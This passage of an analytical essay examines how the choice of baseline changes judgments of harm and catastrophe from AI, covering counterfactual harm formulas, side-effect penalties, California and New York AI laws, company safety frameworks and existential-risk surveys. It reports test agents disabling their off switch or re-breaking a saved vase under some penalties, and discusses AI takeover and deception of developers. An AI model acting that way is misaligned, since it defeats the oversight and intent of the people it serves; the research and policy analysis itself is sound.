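Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what an AI system did with a default action, such as giving a patient a placebo or following standard clinical practice. The harm is the amount by which the person would have been better off under the default. Nobody can know exactly what would have happened, so the formula averages over the possibilities. In simplified notation, it is

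h = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y)).

Here a is the action, y is the actual outcome, y* is an outcome that the default might have produced, and U is how good an outcome is for the person. P(y* | a, y) is the probability that the default would have led to y*, given what happened. Cases where the default would have been worse add nothing to the harm and are counted in a matching formula for benefit. The formula is a version of the counterfactual account of harm in which the alternative can be adjusted.

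Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead, a level of well-being that an outcome must fall below before it can count as harm. An action harms someone if and only if

1. the outcome is worse for them than the default utility, and
2. taking this action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

For the second condition they rely on Halpern's theory of actual causation, which lets us hold some facts as they actually were while we imagine the action away. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, then measure the amount of harm as

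max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

where u is utility, d is the default utility, o is the actual outcome and o′ is the better one. If several alternatives qualify, the largest figure counts.

Both groups discuss the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment 80% survive, but doctors prefer the first.

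| Treatment | Patients who survive | Patients harmed, if the default action is no treatment | Patients harmed, if the default utility is being cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 46% |
| First | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Second | 80% | 10% | 20% |

On Richens and colleagues' definition, the second treatment harms only half of the people it kills, because the disease would have killed the other half. On Beckers and colleagues' definition, it harms all of them, because the treatment killed them before the disease could. Also on their definition, the first treatment harms 16% of patients, because 20% die under it and the second treatment would have saved four-fifths of those. Treating nobody harms 46%, because half die and 92% of those would have survived under at least one of the treatments.

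Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor can avoid all harm by treating nobody. This would be a serious problem for a doctor who cared only about avoiding harm, but Richens and colleagues subtract the harm, multiplied by a "harm aversion" λ, from the expected utility. The second treatment then scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so treating is better when λ is below 3. The figure of 16% is also hard to accept, because the first treatment leaves no patient worse off than the disease would have, and nobody could have known in advance which patients needed the second.

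Changing the default utility can also reverse which option is less harmful. In a case from *Quantifying Harm*, medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery either cures her, at 1, or kills her, at 0. Suppose the surgery has a 20% risk of death. If the default is full health, the medication does a harm of 0.5 and the surgery an expected harm of 0.2. If she has grown used to the medication and the default is 0.5, the medication does no harm and the surgery an expected harm of 0.1. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with heart surgery depends on the same choice of default. Someone who takes ordinary ageing as the default will see launching superintelligence as the harmful option, while someone who takes a cure for ageing as the default may see waiting as the harmful option.

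We can apply both formulas to the confined future if we treat the value of humanity's future as one person's utility. Suppose a safer launch would have led to the future worth 20. If the default action is never building AI, the confined future does no harm, because stagnation is worth only 0.1. The other formula has two baselines and uses the lower one. If the default is the expected value, 8, the harm is 3. If the default is the best feasible future, 100, the harm is 15 rather than 95, because the safer launch would have led only to 20. This limit on using the best feasible future as a standard is sensible because it excludes losses that no available choice could have avoided.

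### Rivals, gifts and missing options

Computer scientists who study causation also face the problem of preemption, in which a second cause would have produced the same effect if the first had not. Beckers and colleagues use the philosopher Ben Bradley's case of Batman, who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him. They hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him. Without the heart attack he would then have lived, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. If laboratory A releases a dangerous system and its rivals then shelve theirs, we can likewise hold fixed that the rivals released nothing and conclude that A's release harms its victims.

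Richens and colleagues also have a version of their formula that counts only some of the causal paths from an action to its outcome. We get the same verdict with it if we leave out the path on which A's release stops the others. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeler too much freedom to get the result they want.

Some freedom in choosing the paths may be necessary, though. In one case, a thief steals one dollar from a man just before another thief would have stolen two. In a second case, someone shoots a prisoner painlessly because there is no other way to spare him death by torture. The cases have the same causal structure, yet it is much more natural to say that the thief harmed his victim than that the shooter did. Beckers and colleagues' definition counts both acts as harms but neither as a "strict harm", because the alternative to each would have been even worse. Choosing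 the paths case by case allows different verdicts, but it requires deciding first which effects matter.

When all three laboratories release at once, holding the other two releases fixed doesn't show that A's release caused the deaths, because everyone would still die without it. Halpern's theory then treats the three releases together as the cause, and A's release as part of it. This is close to plural harm. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating incidents that involve many AI agents, faces the same difficulty. Investigators would replay a recorded incident with one agent disabled and the others free to compensate. If the agents can replace each other, disabling any one of them prevents almost nothing, which the paper calls the "laundering problem". Comparing this with the effect of disabling all of them shows how much the individual and joint effects differ, but not how to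 divide the blame.

Both definitions also avoid the conclusion that Batman harms Robin by keeping his own golf clubs instead of giving them to Robin. Richens and colleagues treat keeping the clubs as the default action, while Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at Robin's well-being without them. Neither definition explains why its default is the right one. Beckers and colleagues say they have no general recipe for choosing a default and that reasonable people can disagree. If Robin were Batman's loyal caddy and had received new clubs every season, they would set the default higher and say that Batman harmed him by keeping the clubs. Likewise, a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States but not in much of Europe.

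If harm is measured against a default utility, someone who merely fails to help can count as doing harm, along with the attacker. Suppose a company keeps a security tool to itself, and criminals then use another company's AI model to shut down a hospital. For the criminals to count as harming the hospital, the default has to be a working hospital. But the hospital would also have kept working if the first company had shared its tool, so that company counts as harming it too. Using a default action instead avoids this result if that action is keeping the tool.

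Default actions have the opposite weakness. Taking the default action never counts as harm, because the action is compared with itself. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug, to which the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor has not harmed the patient. Comparing the drug with no treatment avoids that conclusion, but a company might prefer to use standard industry practice as the default. A developer that followed the practice would then never count as doing harm, however dangerous the practice was.

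The judgment of harm also depends on which options are considered. In another of their cases, a self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds. Its designers assumed that a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures the driver, Bob. The manufacturer compares this with doing nothing, which would have injured him more. Bob says the car should have alerted him, and that he would have avoided both the vehicle and the fence. The car harmed Bob either way, but it strictly harmed him only if alerting him counts as an option. A developer who says that the only alternative to its launch was a worse launch by someone else is also considering only two options.

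### When the baseline keeps moving

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show that comparisons of harm can form a cycle. They imagine three ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Treatment | Outcomes and their probabilities | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rank 1 (1/6), rank 4 (5/6) | 3.5 |
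| Strong antibiotics | Rank 2 (1/2), rank 5 (1/2) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | Rank 3 (5/6), rank 6 (1/6) | 3.5 |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who always accepts a new treatment that helps at least as many patients as it harms would therefore switch from nothing to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to nothing. Sawant and Stensrud conclude that we should compare expected utilities instead, which can't lead to such a cycle.

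Their argument is a sound objection to a rule that counts how many people are worse off but not by how much, and that uses the latest treatment as the next baseline. It does not affect Richens and colleagues' formula if the default stays the same, because each treatment then gets a single score. The result matters more for developers who judge each new model against the previous one.

Other recent definitions also leave the baseline to the user. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the share of people for whom an action turns out worse than some alternative, even though the action is better on average. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm an AI agent expects from a decision relative to a baseline decision.

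### Sushi, a vase and a winding road

Engineers met the same problem when they tried to stop AI agents from doing unnecessary damage. One method is to reduce an agent's usual reward by a penalty that grows as the world departs from a baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested three baselines in very simple simulated worlds.

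The first baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. In a test of this baseline, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry person. Under two of the three penalties tested, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because letting the person eat it would have changed the world irreversibly. This baseline resembles the temporal account of harm, and it gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that it would not cause itself.

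The second baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never done anything. With this baseline, the agent left the sushi alone but failed another test, in which it earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a departure from the baseline. Under several of the penalties, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. An AI system that cured a disease might have a similar reason to let the patients die of something else. In another test, also with this baseline, some penalties that counted only losses led the agent to disable its off switch.

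The third, called stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that step. It passed both the sushi and the vase tests. But if an agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the baseline at that point already includes the breakage, so the designers also have to simulate the future effects of each action. Krakovna and colleagues describe another failure, in which an agent drives along a winding road. If it did nothing at any moment, the car would crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The same flaw would excuse almost any carelessness by an AI developer who believed that the world was heading for disaster anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but admit that it is hard to define one for every task.

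### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Legislators have mostly avoided this difficulty by counting deaths and damage. California enacted SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to either of two results:

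- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. An earlier draft set the first threshold at 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

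New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the governor signed in December 2025 set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She had complained that the bill was not specific enough, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced that version. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final version adopts some of California's key definitions, so its threshold is presumably 50 people, as in California.

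These thresholds are absolute. Suppose a model saves 10,000 lives a year through its medical advice but also helps someone kill 60 people. The 60 deaths exceed California's threshold, and the lives saved do not offset them. In this respect the law resembles the non-comparative account of harm.

The act requires that a model "materially contribute" to the harm, a causal test it doesn't define further. The test seems broad enough to cover each of several systems that together cause a disaster, even if removing any one of them would not have prevented it. If courts instead made a comparison, asking whether the victims would have survived without one particular model, every developer in a race could avoid responsibility.

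The act also excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose AI model). A model that repeats instructions found in a library book therefore creates no catastrophic risk in the legal sense, but the exclusion doesn't apply if the instructions are available only from a rival's chatbot. California's counterfactual baseline leaves out all foundation models so that two companies can't each excuse themselves by pointing to the other. There may be a gap, because someone could publish a chatbot's answer on a website, which looks like a source other than a foundation model.

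Beckers and colleagues counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the original proposal for the EU's AI Act. The final act defines "systemic risk" without specifying a number of deaths. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models, be able to spread widely and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. "Capable" is relative here, because a model qualifies if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Read literally, this means a model could stop qualifying once others overtook it, even if it was as dangerous as before. The act partly avoids this by also setting a fixed threshold, presuming that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

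### Added risk and careless rivals

Comparisons are more explicit in AI companies' own rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined a catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. An event therefore has to satisfy both the causal and the counterfactual accounts of harm. If three companies release equally dangerous models, and any one of them would have been enough for the disaster, then strictly speaking none of the models meets the definition, because the disaster would have happened without it.

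OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its criteria also include whether the danger is new. For biological weapons, the test is whether a model gives a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. This fixed counterfactual baseline can reveal a gradual increase in risk that would look small if each model were compared only with the latest one. If each model raises an attacker's chance of success by 5% over the previous one, twenty models multiply that chance by 2.7 (1.05²⁰).

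The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to "additional expected harm" at a severe scale. This standard is also counterfactual, but it uses probabilities, so nobody has to identify victims who would otherwise have been safe.

Measuring only the risk a model adds is reasonable when an attacker could easily have found the same recipe in a library textbook, because the model then gives the attacker little extra help. On a purely causal account of harm, the model still contributed to any deaths, but a company that used its effort to block textbook chemistry would have less left for real dangers. The case for measuring added risk is weaker when the attacker's alternative is another AI company's product.

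OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's policy at that time had a similar clause, on the grounds that the company would then be adding little to the risk. Anthropic also promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government to act. It has since gone further and dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Google DeepMind has said that its own precautions would protect society only if all relevant developers took similar ones.

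These clauses assume the counterfactual account of harm, applied to one company at a time. Suppose a careless rival has already created a 20% risk of disaster, and each further company that relaxes its safeguards adds two percentage points. Each can say that its own contribution is small, but after ten of them the risk is 40%. OpenAI's conditions reduce this problem, because a company has to disclose what it is doing and remain safer than the rival. But the baseline is still the rival's standard, so a less careful rival makes the safety condition easier to meet.

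The exclusion for public information in California's SB 53 doesn't cover this excuse, but the law doesn't stop companies from using it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and lets them choose the thresholds at which their precautions begin. So a company could write a rival clause into its framework and still comply with the law when it uses that clause.

### A takeover in which nobody dies

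SB 53 counts evading human control as a catastrophic risk only if more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured, or property losses could exceed $1 billion. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and deception by a model that undermines its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If AI systems gained permanent control without hurting anyone, the loss-of-control category would not apply, and the deception category would apply only if the deception made deaths, injuries or property losses on that scale more likely.

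This matters less for a sudden takeover, because AI systems that seized power would probably take more than a billion dollars' worth of property, and a model capable of doing so would also pose a foreseeable risk of killing people. But the confined future could arrive through lawful purchases, contracts and elections, and losing the distant galaxies is not a loss of property because nobody owns them.

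The words "single incident" exclude slow harms too. If a model contributed to 25 accidents that killed 40 people each, 1,000 people would die, but no accident would cross the threshold of 50. Gradual disempowerment may contain no incident. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a related limit, since it tracks dangers whose harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. A permanent loss of control would be impossible to remedy, but people could still reverse a slow decline for most of its course, and safeguards that applied only once they couldn't would come too late.

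One advantage of these thresholds is that regulators can count deaths and dollars, while there is no agreed unit for control over the future. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a systemic risk in its own right, even without deaths. That covers more, but developers and officials must decide how much control people can lose before the risk is unacceptable.

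Researchers have begun to propose measures such as "empowerment", which is roughly how much a person's actions affect what happens next. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) argues that older penalties for side effects can miss a loss of empowerment. If an AI assistant leaves every outcome possible but now decides which one occurs, a bystander loses influence, yet a penalty based on which states the world can still reach stays at zero. The same could be true of a country where people still vote and any party could still win, but AI systems determine the result.

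*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures a person's loss of power as the gap between what they could attain at the start and what actually comes about. Because the starting point stays fixed, this measure would register a slow decline. It also separates the ability to steer events from the luck of having good options, so it would show the loss of control in the confined future even if people there were comfortable.

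California's definition of "catastrophic risk" includes no such measure, and the law's review process might not add one. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The law does not list "catastrophic risk" among the definitions to be reviewed.

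## How much do risk estimates change with the baseline?

Someone who accepts the running example's odds could honestly report a 20%, 84% or 98% chance of catastrophe, depending on how they define catastrophe. Those odds are 20% for extinction, 64% for the confined future, 14% for the future worth 20 and 2% for the best feasible one.

| A future is a catastrophe if it is | Futures that qualify | Chance |
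|---|---|---|
| Worse for people than today, or worse than stagnation | Extinction | 20% |
| More than 50% below the expected value of 8 | Extinction | 20% |
| Below the expected value at all | Extinction, the confined future | 84% |
| More than 90% below the best feasible future | Extinction, the confined future | 84% |
| More than 50% below the best feasible future | Everything except the best feasible future | 98% |

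The second row is Greaves's test with α, the fraction of expected value that a catastrophe must destroy, at 50%. Raising α to 90% doesn't change the answer. Against the best feasible future, however, raising the threshold from more than 90% to more than 95% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 84% to 20%. This is because the confined future loses exactly 95% of the best feasible future's value, and nobody can estimate the value of a distant future that precisely.

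Forecasters rarely publish a full set of odds like this one. They usually answer a single question whose wording determines the baseline, often without anyone having deliberately chosen a baseline.

### Extinction or disempowerment

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question covers every cause, not just AI. The group is also far from typical, because people who think these risks are small rarely work on reducing them.

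Taken literally, the question includes the confined future, so someone who accepts the running odds should answer 84%. Some respondents didn't take it literally. One would not count disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on the future. Another counted it only if few or none of our values survived. A third put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment quite possible, but not necessarily bad. A fourth wondered how much control most of us have over our time now, which uses the status quo as the baseline. The median of 25% therefore combines answers to different questions.

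AI Impacts is a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In its 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

The word "similarly" makes the answer depend on the baseline. Compared with the best feasible future, extinction loses 100% and the confined future 95%, so the two are similarly severe and the running odds give 84%. Compared with today, extinction is the worst possible outcome and the confined future is an improvement, so the answer is 20%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group tested its questions on people who talked aloud as they answered. This works well for finding confusing wording, but it may not reveal when two people find a word clear and understand it differently.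 AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

### Counting deaths

Counting deaths avoids most of this ambiguity. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly polls AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, counted an outcome as a catastrophe if over a tenth of humanity died within five years, measured against the population when those years began. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI directly causes such a catastrophe.

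| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The baseline here is close to the status quo, because the definition compares deaths with the population at the start. If the takeover kills few people, the confined future does not count, and someone with the running odds would answer 20%. But the definition also includes disasters that are far from existential, such as an event that killed 11% of today's population and left about 7 billion survivors, who might recover completely. So we can't treat these figures as an upper or lower limit on existential risk.

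Researchers also disagree about how many deaths make a catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one definition that requires 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and another that requires the deaths of 10% of the world's population, now about 800 million people.

A study of 272 AI experts in late 2025 set a much lower threshold. *New Paper: Prioritizing Risks from AI* explains that an outcome was catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". The experts thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of leading to such an outcome within five years if the world carried on as usual. The lower threshold could explain why these estimates are so much higher than the 1% by 2030 that the panel gave even with rapid progress. Losing $100 billion is a far smaller disaster than losing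 800 million people, and the phrase about intangible impacts might even cover a takeover in which nobody dies.

The panel's estimates fell sharply when the threshold for harm was higher. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. For the death of a tenth of humanity by the same date, the figures were 1% and 5%.

### Less than it could have been

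Rob Bensinger's *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) comes closer to using the best feasible future as its baseline. Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Both asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", first because of too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The 44 who replied gave median answers of 20% and 30%, respectively.

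Unusually, Bensinger also specified a comparison for the first question. He asked respondents to imagine a very similar world that put a huge effort into technical safety, for example by giving ten thousand top researchers the equivalent of 200 years to work on it, but not a world in which God handed us the perfect program. This baseline is more modest than the best feasible future. If the effort would have led to the future worth 20, the confined future falls 75% short. The running odds then give a risk of 84% if "drastically" means by more than half, but 20% if it means by more than nine-tenths.

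When readers asked Bensinger which he meant, he said he would call even a 10% loss of humanity's potential an existential catastrophe. Another participant answered that most people would probably require a far greater loss, as Ord does. Bensinger had left the word vague because he thought many AI disasters would be so extreme that the exact threshold wouldn't matter. That makes sense for someone who expects either extinction or a future close to the best, but not for someone who thinks an intermediate outcome is most likely.

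Some respondents had trouble with the question too. One thought it could describe either a great future that could have been drastically better or a destroyed world, and split the difference by answering 20% to both parts. Another answered 50% to the second question, counting futures in which nobody ever develops sufficiently advanced AI because these also fall far short of what AI could have made possible. On a narrower reading that excluded such stagnation, the same respondent would have said about 15%.

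The next table shows how someone with the odds in the running example would have answered each survey, assuming that AI is the only danger, that everything happens before 2100, and that a takeover kills either everyone or very few people.

| Survey | What counts | Reported median | Answer with the running odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 84% |
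| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or "similarly" severe disempowerment | 5% | 20% or 84% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) | 20% |
| Bensinger, 2021, first question | A future "drastically" worse than with a huge safety effort | 20% | 20% or 84% |

### Different words or different beliefs?

One way to isolate the effect of wording is to ask the same person several questions. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published three estimates. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future by the end of those ten years. At least 24 of those 46 percentage points involve no takeover. The figure quoted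 as Christiano's "probability of doom" can therefore more than double depending on which estimate is used.

Christiano warned readers not to take his numbers too seriously, since he might say 33% one day and 66% the next. Small differences between his estimates therefore mean little. The gap between 20% and 46% is more informative, because he made both estimates together and explained that he expected many bad futures in which people survive.

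Another method is to ask similar groups differently worded questions. AI Impacts assigned its questions at random, so the groups should have had similar beliefs on average. A general question asked about AI advances causing human extinction or similar disempowerment. A narrower one asked about human inability to control advanced AI systems causing the same outcome. The narrower scenario can't be more likely, because the general question already includes it. Yet its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question, and its mean was 19.4%, compared with 16.2%. Naming a particular danger probably made it easier to imagine.

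The effect can be much larger among people with less experience of the subject. In another study, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when the question included the odds of some very rare events as examples. So before we attribute a gap between two surveys to different baselines, we need to check that it isn't just an effect of how the questions were asked.

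We can isolate differences of belief by comparing the estimates of people who use the same definition. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Both groups defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that lasts a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Over eight weeks of reading and discussion, the concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

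Different definitions cannot explain this gap. Nor can ignorance of the other side's case, since the Forecasting Research Institute reports that both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. They also agreed that AI would probably outperform people in almost all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. These are real differences of belief, though they are larger than we would find in most groups because the organisers chose people who strongly disagreed.

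The confined future would not meet the shared definition, because people there are numerous and rich. One AI safety researcher objected that only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI takeovers would qualify, since he expected the economy to grow enormously and the AI systems to keep some people alive. The organisers replied that they had wanted something closer to Ord's definition, but could not find satisfactory criteria for deciding when humanity had lost its long-term potential.

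Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider range of outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10. The medians were now 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The question changed both the period and the range of outcomes, so we can't tell how much each narrowed the gap. The longer period probably mattered a great deal, because the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The wider question still leaves out the confined future, in which well-being is high.

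Many comparisons between surveys mix all of these effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that the event's audience gave a mean of 50.5% on a question adapted from AI Impacts, against the researchers' 16.2%. The audience had chosen to attend, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys. The organisers also added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank space. Any of these differences could have raised the figure.

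People can understand identical wording differently, and their agreement may not mean much. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question word for word. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because they have probably learned from the same published estimates. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. We also can't tell from a shared answer of 10% whether the models compared disempowerment with the present or with the best future.

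### The risk AI causes and the risk AI adds

AI's gross risk is the chance that it causes a catastrophe. Its net risk is the amount by which it raises the total chance of catastrophe. Net risk can be larger or smaller than gross risk, and it can be negative.

Suppose that without advanced AI, 10 out of 100 equally likely futures would contain a catastrophe this century, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. The table shows three ways AI might change this, counting only the first catastrophe in each future.

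| Effect of AI on other dangers | Catastrophes that AI causes | Other catastrophes | Total | Net risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents some of them | 12 | 4 | 16 | +6 |
| Prevents nearly all of them | 8 | 1 | 9 | −1 |
| Makes war more likely | 8 | 12 | 20 | +10 |

In the second row, AI has an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe but still makes the world slightly safer. In the third, the gross risk is also 8%, but the net risk is higher because AI increases tension between states, which leads to wars it doesn't directly cause.

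Gross risk fits the causal account of harm, and net risk fits the counterfactual account. Only net risk needs a baseline, which in the example is a world without advanced AI. For a single company in a race, the net risk could be close to zero even if the gross risk was 8%.

The ninth wave of the expert panel comes close to measuring both. With rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. Experts attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI if progress was rapid, and roughly 30% if it was slow. The Forecasting Research Institute does not give the total for slow progress, but a rough estimate is 7%, since the 2% risk from AI would be about 30% of that. Rapid progress would then add about 8 points to the total, the same as it adds to the risk from AI. These figures suggest that the experts don't expect rapid AI progress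 to change the risk of other catastrophes much.

This calculation is crude, because the median of people's ratios can differ from the ratio of their medians. It also compares rapid with slow progress, rather than AI with no AI. Some of the 8 points may be due to other dangers in a world with rapid progress, such as weaker regulation or tenser relations between the United States and China.

AI accounted for a smaller share of the risk in older forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which also defined a catastrophe as the death of over 10% of humanity, superforecasters put the total risk by 2100 at 9.05% and the risk from AI at 2.13%, just under a quarter of the total. AI experts put the risk from AI at 12%. The difference between these forecasts and those from 2026 doesn't measure how opinion has changed, because the later forecasts assumed a particular speed of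 progress and came from a different group.

Questions about AI's net effects can also have unclear baselines. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of the panel's experts expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years. This is consistent with their estimates of catastrophic risk, since something can be good overall and still carry a 5% chance of disaster. But some experts may have compared the country's future with today, and others with what it would be like without AI.

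### What an estimate must state

Leading researchers often give risk estimates without details that readers need, such as the period covered. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three recent estimates of the risk from AI. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but didn't name a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

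The first two estimates might not disagree. A constant risk of 10% per decade would add up to about 54% by 2100. A constant risk is unlikely, but we can't rule it out because the second estimate has no date. The third estimate depends on a condition that may not hold. Someone might accept the 70% but think that a slowdown has an even chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%. Their overall estimate would then be 40%. Christiano's estimates also depend on assumptions. He gave a 15% chance that AI systems built by people would take over, but about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it.

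To make two estimates comparable, forecasters need to state:

- which outcomes count, and how large a loss has to be
- what they are comparing those outcomes with
- the period covered
- what they assume about AI progress and about efforts to make it safer
- whether the figure is the risk that AI causes or the risk that it adds.

A forecaster who doesn't want to choose a baseline can give separate odds for several concrete outcomes, such as extinction, survival under permanent AI control, and survival with humans in charge. Readers can then add up the odds of the outcomes they consider catastrophic. These odds are enough if the baseline is today, but comparing outcomes with the expected value also requires a value for each outcome. If someone valued the confined future at 50 instead of 5, the same odds would give an expected value of 36.8 instead of 8, and the future worth 20 would become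 worse than the confined one.

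## What should be done first under each baseline?

Changing the baseline does not always change what we should do. Suppose one policy shifts ten percentage points of probability from extinction to the confined future, and another shifts ten points from the confined future to the future worth 20. On the running example's scale, the first policy adds 0.5 to expected value (10% of 5) and the second adds 1.5 (10% of 15). The second policy adds three times as much whether we measure outcomes from today or from the best feasible future, because subtracting the same number from every outcome doesn't change the differences between them.

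The baseline does matter to people who try to minimise the chance of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is a future worse for people than today, the first policy cuts the risk from 20% to 10% and the second leaves it unchanged. If it is any future worth less than the expected 8, the first policy leaves the risk unchanged and the second cuts it from 84% to 74%. The baseline also matters to anyone who gives losses more weight than missed gains. In practice, people who compare the future with today tend to think of people alive now, while those who compare it with the best feasible future tend to count everyone who might ever live. Much of the disagreement over priorities comes from this difference in whom they count.

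### Speed against safety

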